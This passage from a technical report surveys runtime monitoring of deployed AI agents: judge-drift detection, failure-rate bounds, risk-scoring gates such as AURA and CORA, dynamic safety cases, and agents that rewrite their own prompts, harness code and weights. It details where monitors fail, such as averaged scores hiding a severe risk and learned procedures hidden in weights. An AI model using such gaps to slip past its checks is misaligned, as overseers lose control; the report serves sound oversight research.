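where λ is the stake, which the monitor sets from earlier results. If the judge has not changed, g averages q₀ and the wealth has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often the operator looks. With five scoring criteria and two directions of change to watch, Li sets the alarm at a wealth of 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 10%. Ordinary tests lack this protection. When Li repeated a standard test after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams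 where nothing had changed.

The number of anchors matters a great deal. Li made the judge artificially stricter and ran each condition 60 times. The table below shows how often the monitor reported no change, a change in the product or a change in the judge. When both had changed, the correct verdict was "judge", because scores from a changed judge cannot show that the product got worse.

| What changed | 200 anchors, one after every 5 items | 50 anchors, one after every 20 items |
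|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None 58, product 0, judge 2 | None 60, product 0, judge 0 |
| Product | None 17, product 41, judge 2 | None 20, product 40, judge 0 |
| Judge | None 0, product 0, judge 60 | None 0, product 48, judge 12 |
| Both | None 0, product 0, judge 60 | None 0, product 50, judge 10 |

With few anchors, the stricter judge lowered the live scores and set off the product alarm before the monitor had enough evidence about the judge. An operator might then have rolled back an agent that was working properly. More anchors solved this problem, but the monitor still missed 17 of the 60 real declines in the product.

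Li also tested two changes to real judges. After a switch from one Gemini model to another, the monitor identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs on chat responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, it correctly identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chat responses, provided it waited up to 300 items before attributing the change to the product. Neither dataset contains agent traces, which are longer and may be harder to score consistently.

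Anchors cannot detect every loss of accuracy in a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with human scores because the cases change. If the retailer starts selling subscriptions, a judge that scores parcel complaints well may misjudge cancellations, while its scores on the old parcel anchors stay the same. To notice the problem, the retailer needs people to score a sample of recent conversations and add some of them to the anchors. Rewriting the judge's prompt to handle cancellations may make it worse at scoring parcel complaints, so the old anchors remain useful for checking the new prompt.

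## Updating an estimate of risk from runtime evidence

A drift monitor can alert an operator when an agent has probably got worse, but the operator also needs a numerical estimate of the risk and a way to update it as new sessions arrive.

### Counting clean sessions

The simplest estimate comes from a count. Suppose the refund agent completes n independent sessions without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

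(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 3,000 clean sessions, the bound is 0.1%. At 10,000 sessions a month, a failure rate at that bound would mean about ten serious failures. One serious failure in the 3,000 sessions would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

Now suppose the agent changes every 500 sessions. After 3,000 sessions, only the last 500 belong to the current version, so the bound is 0.6%, or 60 failures a month. Running more sessions doesn't lower this bound, because each change restarts the count. To reach 0.1%, the retailer would have to keep one version unchanged for 3,000 sessions, or about nine days.

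The formula also assumes that the evaluator notices every serious failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles. Another assumption is that sessions are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independent tests leads engineers to make overly optimistic reliability claims. An agent's sessions share a memory, so one bad note can affect many of them. If sessions succeed or fail together in groups of ten, 3,000 sessions provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1%.

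### Reusing evidence from earlier versions

Old sessions are often still useful after a change. If the only change is a corrected spelling in the greeting, the earlier 2,500 sessions are still informative. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), changes to a system's configuration, its use and its evaluator can each invalidate a different part of an assessment. A new refund procedure casts doubt on old payment results, but earlier tests of a hard limit in the payment tool still count if the agent cannot edit or bypass the tool. If only the judge has changed, the retailer can keep the old traces but must rescore them before combining them with new ones.

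Engineers have faced this problem with ordinary products. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses when a product's service history can support its use in a new environment, such as a commercial component becoming part of a safety system. Schäbe and Braband note that most recent approaches rest on elementary probability and lead to very restrictive requirements.

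Pooling sessions from the old and new versions can hide a new fault. Suppose the new version fails five times in its first 500 sessions, a rate of 1%. If the retailer adds 3,000 clean sessions from the old version, the combined rate falls to 0.14%, and with 30,000 it falls to 0.016%. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes the same effect in Bayesian estimates, which start from a prior belief and revise it as data arrive. The more data engineers have on the old system, the more slowly the estimate approaches the new failure rate. The paper instead recommends estimating the expected change in reliability, which requires expert judgement.

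A compromise is to count each old session as a fraction of a new one. If the retailer counts the 2,500 old sessions at one-fifth each, they add 500 to the 500 current ones, and a record with no failures gives a bound of 0.3%. The choice of fraction is a judgement, although the retailer could base it on how much earlier changes of the same kind altered the failure rate. Developers can also use related bounds to decide whether to accept a change.

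### Rare harms and changing tasks

Even an agent that never changes may not run long enough to provide evidence about rare harms. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million sessions takes about 3 million clean sessions, which would take the refund agent 25 years. More severe harms also require more evidence. A clean record that rules out only failure rates above 0.1% is reassuring about a mistaken $100 payment, which has an expected cost of at most 10 cents per session, but almost useless for a $1 million data leak, which could still have an expected cost of up to $1,000 per session.

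The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks in the sample. If lost parcels make up 2% of the 3,000 sessions, the agent has handled 60 of them, and the bound for lost parcels alone is 5%. If a courier strike then raises their share to 30%, the agent could fail seriously on lost parcels in up to 1.5% of all sessions, 15 times the original bound, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents statistical tests for this kind of shift. They raise an alarm when a change in the data significantly increases a model's errors, and ignore harmless changes. As with Li's drift monitor, operators can check the results continuously without increasing the rate of false alarms. The tests need true labels for some cases, but the labels can arrive late.

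Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels required by adding synthetic labels from a model. Their monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound on running risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

The retailer could have a model judge label every conversation and a person label a small sample. The guarantee limits false alarms, but the monitor may still miss a real increase in risk or catch it late.

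### Inferring hidden sources of risk

A failure count gives no indication of which part of a system is responsible. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that estimates where risk comes from and then changes the system to reduce it. They define risk as expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

where p(ω) is the probability of an outcome and L(ω) is the harm it causes. They divide this total approximately among three sources, the system's datasets, hardware and models, and give each source a risk budget.

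The monitor treats the AI system as a black box. At each step t, it receives only yₜ, the system's input and action, so it cannot observe any of these risks directly. CENTRY represents the risk from each source as a hidden state that changes slowly. A separate, fast-changing state tracks the current interaction, so the monitor can distinguish one odd exchange from a lasting problem. The monitor stores an average and a measure of uncertainty for each state. Developers set the initial values from evidence such as dataset documentation, the available computing power and the model's known weaknesses.

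After each interaction, the monitor updates its beliefs about the hidden states, zₜ, using Bayes' rule:

updated belief in zₜ ∝ p(yₜ | zₜ) × previous belief in zₜ

The middle term is the probability of the observed interaction if the hidden states had those values, and ∝ means "proportional to". In practice, a trained network would approximate the calculation. It could learn partly from a database of past cases in which investigators found evidence of what caused the behaviour.

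Banerjee and Raju illustrate the cycle with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about using two medicines together, and the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed.

1. From earlier interactions, the monitor had predicted a cautious reply with probability 0.96 and a confident reply without citations with probability 0.04.
2. It calculates its surprise as −ln(0.04), or 3.22. This exceeds the threshold of 2.5, so the monitor flags the reply for further investigation.
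3. It updates the hidden states and converts each into a rating, here the probability that the state is above zero. The dataset state has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a rating of 0.977. The ratings for hardware and the model are 0.011 and 0.036.
4. It compares the ratings with their thresholds of 0.3 for datasets and 0.2 for each of the others. Only the dataset rating is too high. Because it is also above 0.9, the monitor chooses the stricter of two interventions. It disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.
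5. It updates its own model and forecasts the effect of the intervention. The average of the dataset state becomes 0.3 × 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.4, and the forecast rating is 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers, and the formula in the last step, for illustration. The rating therefore falls from 0.977 to 0.02 before the assistant has answered another question. Only later interactions would provide evidence of whether the intervention worked.

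Surprise does not determine the intervention, because an unexpected reply may be harmless and an expected one harmful. If the refund agent's payments drift upward gradually, for example, CENTRY may learn to predict larger refunds, and its surprise may stay low throughout. The problem would then have to show up in the risk ratings.

The framework's mathematical guarantees depend on demanding conditions. Under one theorem, all three risks stay within budget over T future steps with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the monitor estimates the probabilities of exceeding the budgets accurately enough. The simplest version allows each source of risk a violation probability of δ/(3T) at each step. For a 5% overall limit over 100 steps, that is one in 6,000. By the 3/n rule, checking a probability that small would take about 18,000 observations without a violation, under stable conditions.

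The three sources also don't fit an agent that rewrites its harness well. The refund agent's lost-parcel note is not hardware or part of the model. The note might count as data in CENTRY, as the medical assistant's retrieval source does. CENTRY has no separate component for tools or human oversight, though Banerjee and Raju say developers could add them.

CENTRY's developers have not yet tested it in a real deployment or on benchmark data, so there is no evidence that its ratings predict incidents. They suggest degrading one component at a time and checking whether the corresponding rating rises while the others stay fairly stable.

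### Scoring an action in context

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score individual actions, usually before an agent carries them out. A language model scores an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy or reversibility, in each relevant context. AURA then combines the scores:

γ = Σ_d u_d Σ_c p(c|d) s(c,d)

Here s(c,d) is the score for dimension d in context c, p(c|d) is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u_d is the weight of the dimension. The context weights within each dimension add to 1. Dividing γ by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a final score from 0 to 100. In the sample settings, AURA approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and refers those with higher scores to a person.

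Suppose the refund agent wants to pay 140 for a lost parcel. Financial loss scores 0.9 for the amount and 0.7 for the customer's history, which average 0.8 with equal context weights. Privacy scores 0.2 and reversibility 0.5. If all three dimensions have equal weight, the final score is 50, so AURA applies a safeguard. If the retailer gives financial loss three times the weight of each other dimension, the same refund scores 62 and goes to a person.

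Averaging can also hide a severe problem. With equal weights, an action that scores 1.0 on one dimension and 0.1 on nine others gets a final score of 19, which is low enough for approval under the sample threshold. AURA calculates how unevenly the risk is spread and recommends reviewing such outliers, but an operator has to build that check into the approval rule.

AURA stores earlier actions with their scores, contexts and safeguards. If a new action exactly matches a stored one, AURA reuses the old score. If it is a near match, AURA recalculates only the parts where the context differs. If there is no close match, AURA assesses the action in full. People can correct or delete entries, and their feedback can change later scores.

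This history saves time and makes the scores more consistent, but it consists mainly of previous assessments. If the first score for a lost-parcel refund was too low, AURA can repeat the mistake. It can also reuse an old score after the agent changes its refund procedure, if the stored description of the action still matches. The retailer could avoid this by including the harness version in the context, so that a new procedure triggers a new assessment.

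Satta Chiris and Mishra demonstrate AURA on one illustrative case, a web agent about to submit a user's details to an untrusted site. The action scores 58, just below the sample threshold for human review, and AURA has the agent confirm the email address and verify the user before continuing. They list benefits such as fewer unintended registrations, but do not measure these in a deployment or simulation, or compare the scores with later incidents. They also warn that language models can score equivalent descriptions differently and are not reliable risk evaluators on their own in most contexts.

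### Allowing an action only within a safety margin

Some designs compare an upper bound on risk with what the operator is willing to accept. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, allow an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε

where S(x) estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, B(x) is an estimated upper bound on unobserved risk and ε is the safety margin. B adds together risks from behavioural drift, unequal treatment of different groups and sequences of actions that each look harmless. Marín and Chaudhary call the rule a design principle and do not claim to have proved that these three terms cover every risk.

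They also combine three safety measures into an index from −1 to 1, with fixed weights of 0.5 for drift, 0.3 for fairness and 0.2 for stability. In a calculated example, a loan agent gradually blocks more applications from a minority group. After 500 applications, the difference in block rates exceeds the permitted limit, but the index is still 0.634 because drift and stability score well. The system also checks each limit separately, so it would still detect the violation.

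The index gives a poor forecast in this example too. At application 300, it predicts a failure 1,219 applications later, whereas the fairness limit would be crossed after another 181. Marín and Chaudhary call the index's estimate conservative, but an operator who relied on it would act too late. They calculated these figures from assumed values and have not yet evaluated the system empirically.

Limits on single actions can still allow too much risk in total. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the agent a risk budget. Each action has a conservative risk score, and the system allows the action only if its score fits within the remaining budget, then subtracts that score. With a budget of 50, the refund agent could take two actions that score 20 each, but not a third. According to the paper, the agent may refuse to act if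 no safer alternative exists. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead uses an agent's current state to estimate the probability that it will remain safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

All these rules depend on the quality of their risk estimates. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, instead set their threshold using actions whose outcomes people have labelled. Their system is for agents that operate mobile phones. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap or typed entry, and the system executes actions that score at or below the threshold τ. It chooses the highest threshold for which

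(H(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled actions, H(τ) is the number of harmful ones that would pass and α is the harm budget. With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful actions. With fewer than 99 labelled actions, no threshold meets a 1% budget.

Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as a limit on the average share of autonomous actions that are harmful. Their formula gives a weaker guarantee, because it divides the number of harmful actions executed by the number of all actions proposed. If the system executes only a fifth of the proposals, up to 5% of the executed actions could be harmful without exceeding the budget.

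*CASEL* (2026) directly bounds the average loss among executed actions, where each loss can be any value from 0 to 1. For one threshold fixed in advance, the 95% bound is approximately the observed average loss plus √(3/(2n)), where n is the number of executed actions. With no observed loss in 3,000 executed actions, the bound is 2.2%. This is much higher than the 0.1% from counting clean sessions, because the formula allows for partial losses and adds the same margin even when no loss is observed. The bound applies to the average over all executed actions, so losses can still be high in one group, such as payments to new customers.

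The guarantee in Feng and colleagues' method also depends on new actions resembling the labelled ones. The researchers propose reweighting the labelled data when the mix of apps changes, and keeping related actions together when splitting the data. They report that the system met its risk target on benchmarks, including a new one with 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. They did not test it in live deployment, so the results provide no evidence about incidents among real users.

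### Safety cases that change with the evidence

An operator still has to explain why the bounds and test results justify leaving an agent running. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The system is presumed unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Some AI laboratories write safety cases for their models, and the retailer could write one for its agent.

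| Part | In the refund agent's case | A change that requires review |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Serious payment errors in fewer than 0.1% of sessions | The retailer raises the refund limit |
| Argument | A clean record and a hard payment limit make the agent safe enough | The agent gains another way to pay customers |
| Evidence | 3,000 clean sessions from the current version | The agent adopts a new procedure |
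| Scope | Complaints about parcels | The retailer starts selling subscriptions |

A dynamic safety case links these parts to live evidence. When the refund agent adopts a new procedure, the system would mark the old session count as outdated. After 500 clean sessions, the new bound would be 0.6%, which is too high to support the 0.1% objective. The retailer could require human approval for payments until it had more evidence, or argue that the change could not affect payments and keep some of the old count. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* suggests monitoring lightly between fuller assessments and writing the triggers for reassessment into the original claim.

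This is difficult to do at scale. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that dynamic cases need continuous evidence and ways to verify it and track which version it came from. Operators may have more data than they can process, and arguments are hard to revise automatically when a system's behaviour changes. A program can easily replace 0.1% with 0.6%, but detecting that a new tool has undermined the argument about payment limits is much harder.

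### Subjective weights behind precise scores

The lost-parcel refund scored 50 or 62 depending on one weight, although the facts were the same. This is a serious objection to systems like AURA because a precise score can look like a measurement when it mostly reflects somebody's priorities. CENTRY has a similar weakness, since its ratings depend on the initial beliefs that developers choose.

One reply is that people make these judgements anyway, and a formula at least makes them visible. AURA lets operators inspect and edit its weights, which is harder to do with a reviewer's unexplained decision. Operators can also test how much a weight matters. In the refund example, AURA refers the payment to a person once financial loss has at least 2.5 times the weight of each other dimension, so the retailer can debate whether financial loss should count that much. But visible weights can still be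 wrong, and this test does not show whether the language model's scores are accurate.

Bayesians can reply that initial beliefs matter less as data accumulate. This reply is more convincing for a stable system with observable failures than for CENTRY, which never observes its hidden states directly. An agent that changes every 500 sessions may also change again before the data outweigh the initial beliefs. Banerjee and Raju recommend starting with vague beliefs when knowledge is weak and checking how much the results depend on them.

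Calibration against real outcomes is a stronger answer. In Feng and colleagues' method, halving every risk score would halve the threshold and leave the decisions unchanged. The scores only need to rank actions well enough to be useful, and the labelled outcomes determine the threshold. People still have to decide what counts as harm and how much to accept, and they need new labels when the agent or its tasks change.

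The retailer could check AURA's scores in a similar way by saving each one before the agent acts and comparing it with later losses. But AURA would send the riskiest refunds to a person, so the retailer would rarely learn what would have happened if the agent had paid them automatically. To find out, it could let the agent pay a small random sample of low-value, high-scoring refunds, though some of these payments would be bad.

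## How agents revise their instructions, memory, tools, code and weights

An operator who finds a fault in a running agent can repair it by adding a sentence to the instructions, adding a tool, reordering the steps, or changing the harness code or model weights. In some systems, the agent makes the repair instead of a person.

### A loop run by people

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo AI, an assistant for more than 30,000 NVIDIA employees, about 800 of whom use it each week. A router model sends each question to one of seven specialists, such as one for company policies. Other models then rephrase the question, search for documents and write an answer. NVIDIA's engineers improve the assistant using the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop from self-adaptive software.

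In the period studied, employees gave 729 positive and 495 negative ratings. The engineers traced 26 of the negative ratings to the router. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the holiday specialist, although the answer was in the company policies. They also checked 250 of the negative cases for rephrasing errors. In one, the assistant had expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". The engineers estimate that such errors caused 3.2% of the negative ratings. The project did not address the causes of the remaining 91.5%.

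To find more training examples, the engineers asked a model judge to look for wrongly routed questions. By Shukla and colleagues' own counts, only 32 of the 140 questions it flagged were real errors, so 77% of its flags were false alarms. They nevertheless report 77% as its detection rate for routing errors.

The engineers then trained a model with 8 billion weights to replace the router, which had 70 billion. Training raised the share of questions the small model sent to the right specialist from 14% to 96%, the same as the large model. The small model took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.26 for the large one. A second small model took over the rephrasing, which raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5% and cut the time from 1.9 seconds to 1.1. Together, the two changes cut about one second from the wait for an answer, which had been about 12 seconds for employees.

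The evidence for better answers is weaker. The engineers generated all 5,000 examples for the rephrasing model from four real errors and kept 500 of them for the final test. The test questions therefore resemble the training questions, and a gain of 3.7 points on so few questions could be chance. The study shows two repaired questions but does not report whether negative ratings became less common.

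People diagnosed the errors, chose the repairs and built the new models, so this is redevelopment, although Shukla and colleagues call the result a self-improving system. The agents described below write at least some of their own changes.

### Instructions and stored lessons

The simplest thing for an agent to revise is the text its model reads. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), the agent has written lessons in three layers, which the harness places at the start of every run. After a batch of tasks, the same model that did the work reads the traces and rewrites the lessons. The system adopts the new text only if it improves the agent's score on separate tasks.

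Shen, Li and Zhang (2026), in *SkillOpt-Lite*, apply a similar loop to a skill file:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the system saves each trace, with its score, as a separate file.
2. A coding agent searches these files, groups similar failures and reads the most informative traces.
3. The coding agent makes a small edit to the skill to correct a failure that several traces share.
4. The system tests the edited skill on separate tasks and keeps it if the score improves. The best version so far replaces the file that later runs load.

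The third step is to look for failures that appear in more than one trace, because a single trace may record an exception, such as the refund of 140 that a supervisor approved for one lost parcel.

In a pilot, Shen and colleagues let a coding agent edit the skills after one batch, without the fourth step. On two benchmarks, the edited skills beat a more elaborate method that had made four full passes through the training tasks, but on spreadsheets the edited skill did worse than the original. With the full loop, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 73.6% on a mathematics benchmark but only from 72.4% to 79.0% on a search benchmark.

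Learned skills can also pay for themselves quickly. In *GDPevo* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, a skill learned from examples raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 15.14 percentage points and cut the cost of each task by 20.88%. With the cost of writing the skill spread over five new tasks, the average was $1.296 per task, compared with $1.294 without the skill. Any further task would cost less with the skill than without it. But *GDPevo* also describes an agent that applied its learned rules too widely and performed worse than before. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it applied a rule about lost parcels to late ones.

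### Tools and workflows

An agent that repeats a calculation can turn it into a tool. Wei and colleagues report figures for DSH Everything, a plug-in that lets OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, create tools during a task and keep them for later ones. In a simulated office job, spreadsheets from different regions vary in language and content but need similar calculations. Codex writes one tool to look up entries in batches and another to summarise them. On the first task, the new tools cut tool calls from 13 to 3 but increased token use by 15.7% and time by 54.9%. After five tasks, the plug-in had saved 110,351 tokens and about 23 seconds in total.

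These savings need confirmation. The first task used 6,453 extra tokens in one set of results and 4,895 in another, and Wei and colleagues cannot reconcile the two figures. They also want repeated runs and a check that work quality stayed the same. Live-SWE-agent, a software agent in the survey by Ren and colleagues, likewise builds and revises its tools while it works.

A workflow sets the order of steps and which component handles each one. Wei and colleagues count a change as a workflow revision if it rearranges existing components without rewriting them. For instance, the refund agent might start checking the courier's records before it offers any money.

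*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compares many systems, including MoSIB, which maintains several specialised versions of a harness and records how each performs on different groups of tasks. A separate coding model revises the versions, and the system tunes a router to choose which one handles each later request. Shah and Kathrotia report that MoSIB works better than a single harness. MoSIB also rewrites the code of each version, so routing may account for only part of the gain.

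### Harness code

Better instructions cannot fix every failure. If the refund agent's harness attaches a customer's message to the wrong order, the model may reason correctly and still refund the wrong person. Shah and Kathrotia suggest a way to tell harness failures from model failures. If the model identifies the right action but a tool rejects its format, or the harness drops information the model needs, the harness is at fault. If the tools work, the model has all the information it needs and every retry still fails, the model has probably reached its limit, and the system should not change the harness.

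Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOSS* that agents should therefore be able to rewrite their own harness code. Code takes effect whether or not the model follows an instruction, and it does not lose influence as the agent accumulates notes. But Wei and colleagues warn that a change to shared code can alter the inputs of components that nobody edited. In tests on software repairs, Shah and Kathrotia found that revising one module at a time, with a check on each revision, worked better than rewriting the whole harness and used far fewer tokens.

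The Moss system runs on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through services such as Slack and Discord. Moss scans recent conversations for weak answers, and users can also flag an answer they dislike. Once it has a batch of failures and receives a command to start, it calls an outside coding agent for each of seven stages:

1. Locate the fault.
2. Plan a repair.
3. Review the plan.
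4. Write the code.
5. Review the code.
6. Score the new version on the failed tasks, which it has attempted in temporary copies of the system.
7. Decide whether to finish, try again or give up.

If the new version succeeds, Moss notifies the user and waits for permission to install it. It then replaces the running software but keeps the user's memory, sessions and passwords. Over the next 90 seconds, it checks whether the new version is running properly and restores the old one if it is not. These checks can detect a crash, but not a version that runs smoothly and gives worse answers.

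Cai and colleagues tested Moss on two office problems, each in Chinese and English. After one round of repair, the average score across the four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 out of 1, but only one task's average reached the pass mark of 0.75. The same tasks had guided the repair, so the result shows that Moss can fix a known failure but doesn't show that the agent improved on other tasks. The researchers automated the user's consent for this test.

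HarnessOpt, which Shen and colleagues developed from their skill loop, takes a similar approach with less supervision. It first runs all the training tasks, then a diagnostic agent proposes changes to the harness. A user must approve this first proposal. In later rounds, a coding agent edits the harness without approval, and HarnessOpt uses automatic tests to choose which edits to keep.

HarnessOpt produced GPT-5.4-nano's large gain on SpreadsheetBench. The table shows the effects of the skill and the code separately.

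| What changed | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% | 37.4% |
| Skill only | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Harness code only | 76.5% | 83.6% |
| Both | 77.6% | 85.8% |

The skill alone was enough to produce most of the improvement. The code changes dealt with a narrower problem. Both models tended to repeat the same reasoning after a tool failed, so the new harness detects the repetition and retries with less reasoning. Shen and colleagues emphasise that the improved small model beat the 76.2% that GPT-5.5 scored with an older skill method. But GPT-5.5 was 8.2 points ahead when it received the same treatment, and Wei and colleagues add that the comparison does not hold costs equal. Shen and colleagues chose SpreadsheetBench because harness changes made little difference on most of their six datasets.

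### Searching through many versions

Moss and HarnessOpt repair one current version of an agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, instead search through a growing archive of versions. They take the idea of a self-rewriting program from Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine but replace its proofs with coding tests. The search begins with one agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats four steps:

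1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more.
4. A new agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

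Keeping weaker agents helped, since the best agent descended from two versions that did worse than their parents. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and begun making several attempts and having a model choose the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The archive only supports the search, so an operator would still have to choose a version and release it.

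The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison described in the same year, also solves coding tasks and edits its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe its method as hill climbing, or building on the best result so far. This kind of search is simpler, but it can get stuck when an improvement first requires a change that makes results worse.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure that turns test logs into ideas for improvement. This limits a coding agent less than other agents, because getting better at coding also makes it better at editing itself, while getting better at a task like writing poetry would not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, and lets the second part rewrite both.

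The researchers ran the system five times on two tasks outside coding. In the first, it predicted whether conferences would accept research papers. Its median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%. The original agent scored 0 because it did not answer in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. A reviewing agent designed by people scored 63%, which is within the new system's 95% confidence interval of 59% to 75%. In the second task, the system wrote reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. It practised on making the robot walk and was tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted by hand scored 59% on the first task and 0.348 on the second, and neither score was statistically significantly different from the new system's.

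A further experiment tested whether the system had become better at making improvements. The researchers gave it a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped the improving part from changing itself. Over 50 rounds, the original improving part produced a median gain of zero, while versions that had developed on the earlier tasks produced large gains. These versions had added features that are useful for almost any task, such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, the system could not edit the rules for testing agents and choosing parents, which people had written.

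### Model weights

All of the systems that rewrite code in the last two sections leave the model's weights alone. NVIDIA's engineers changed weights with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves an existing weight matrix W as it is and learns two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training sets only about 131,000 numbers. Staff chose the training data for NVIDIA's router, including corrected examples, and the assistant used the new weights once engineers deployed the new model.

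An agent could in principle run this process itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but leave this for later work because of the computing power it would need. *Harness-Zero* (2026) instead tries to train the behaviour of an improved harness into the model. If this works, an operator who compares only harness files could miss a learned procedure, because it would be in the weights.

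### Equal budgets and new tasks

Improving a harness takes many trial runs, and an agent might do just as well if it spent those runs on extra attempts at the task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They gave each method a budget of five rounds and averaged the results over three models. When test results were available, agents solved 67.6% of tasks with the original harness and 69.7% with the evolved one. They solved 82.0% by making five separate attempts with the original harness and using the tests to pick a correct one. Without test results, repeated attempts solved 72.3%, and the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original.

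This comparison understates the value of improving the harness, because an improved harness can serve thousands of later tasks, whereas making five attempts takes five times the compute on each one. Some agents also cannot make five attempts. The refund agent, for example, must not pay a customer five times to see which payment works best.

But a reusable harness needs to help with new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to select the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the harness evolved. With two runs of each task, the test could have missed a gain of a few points, but it rules out anything like the large improvements that other studies report.

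*DarwinX* (2026) partly addresses the question of token use. Its evolved harness scored 83.2% on the same benchmark with GPT-5.5, compared with 78.0% for a standard harness that let the model reason for longer. The evolved harness used about four times as many tokens on six newly solved tasks but hardly any more on the 69 that both harnesses solved. This suggests that it uses extra tokens mainly where they help. However, *DarwinX* compares it with longer reasoning in another harness, not with the repeated attempts that did best in Wang and colleagues' study.

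*HarnessBank* (2026) gives stronger evidence that gains can carry over to new tasks. It selected each evolved harness on training tasks and scored it once on tasks the agent had never seen. All six gains it reports were statistically significant. The study used Qwen3.6-27B, which is smaller than most of the models in the Terminal-Bench study, so a better harness may have had more errors to correct.

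Wang and colleagues also found gains in long games with detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. When the agents could revise only their memory, Opus scored 59.3 and Terra 25.9, so the new skills and tools contributed substantially. But each harness adapted to a single game, and the experiment did not test whether the revised harness would help in another.

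### The starting harness and a change of model

A large gain may also reflect a poor starting point. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, asked five models to improve simple harnesses within a fixed testing budget, and scored the results on hidden tasks. They measure the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves:

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

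For example, a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 gives g = 0.25. The next table converts their best average results back into ordinary scores and compares them with existing harnesses that the team ran unmodified.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Best existing harness | Best evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34% | 73% | 78% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 70% | 76% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 61% | 45% |
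| GAIA | 0% | 51% | 45% |

The evolved harnesses were far better than the starting ones, but an existing harness did better still on two of the four benchmarks. On the other two, the evolved harnesses beat an existing one by about five points. Similarly, the best evolved harness in *Evo-Bench* (2026) scored 46.3, just below the 47.5 of a reference harness designed for each domain.

Gains also shrink as the starting harness improves. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the average g was 0.310 when starting from a harness that did not work, 0.163 from a standard agent and 0.023 from a strong research agent. An operator with a well-developed agent should therefore expect much smaller gains than the headline figures.

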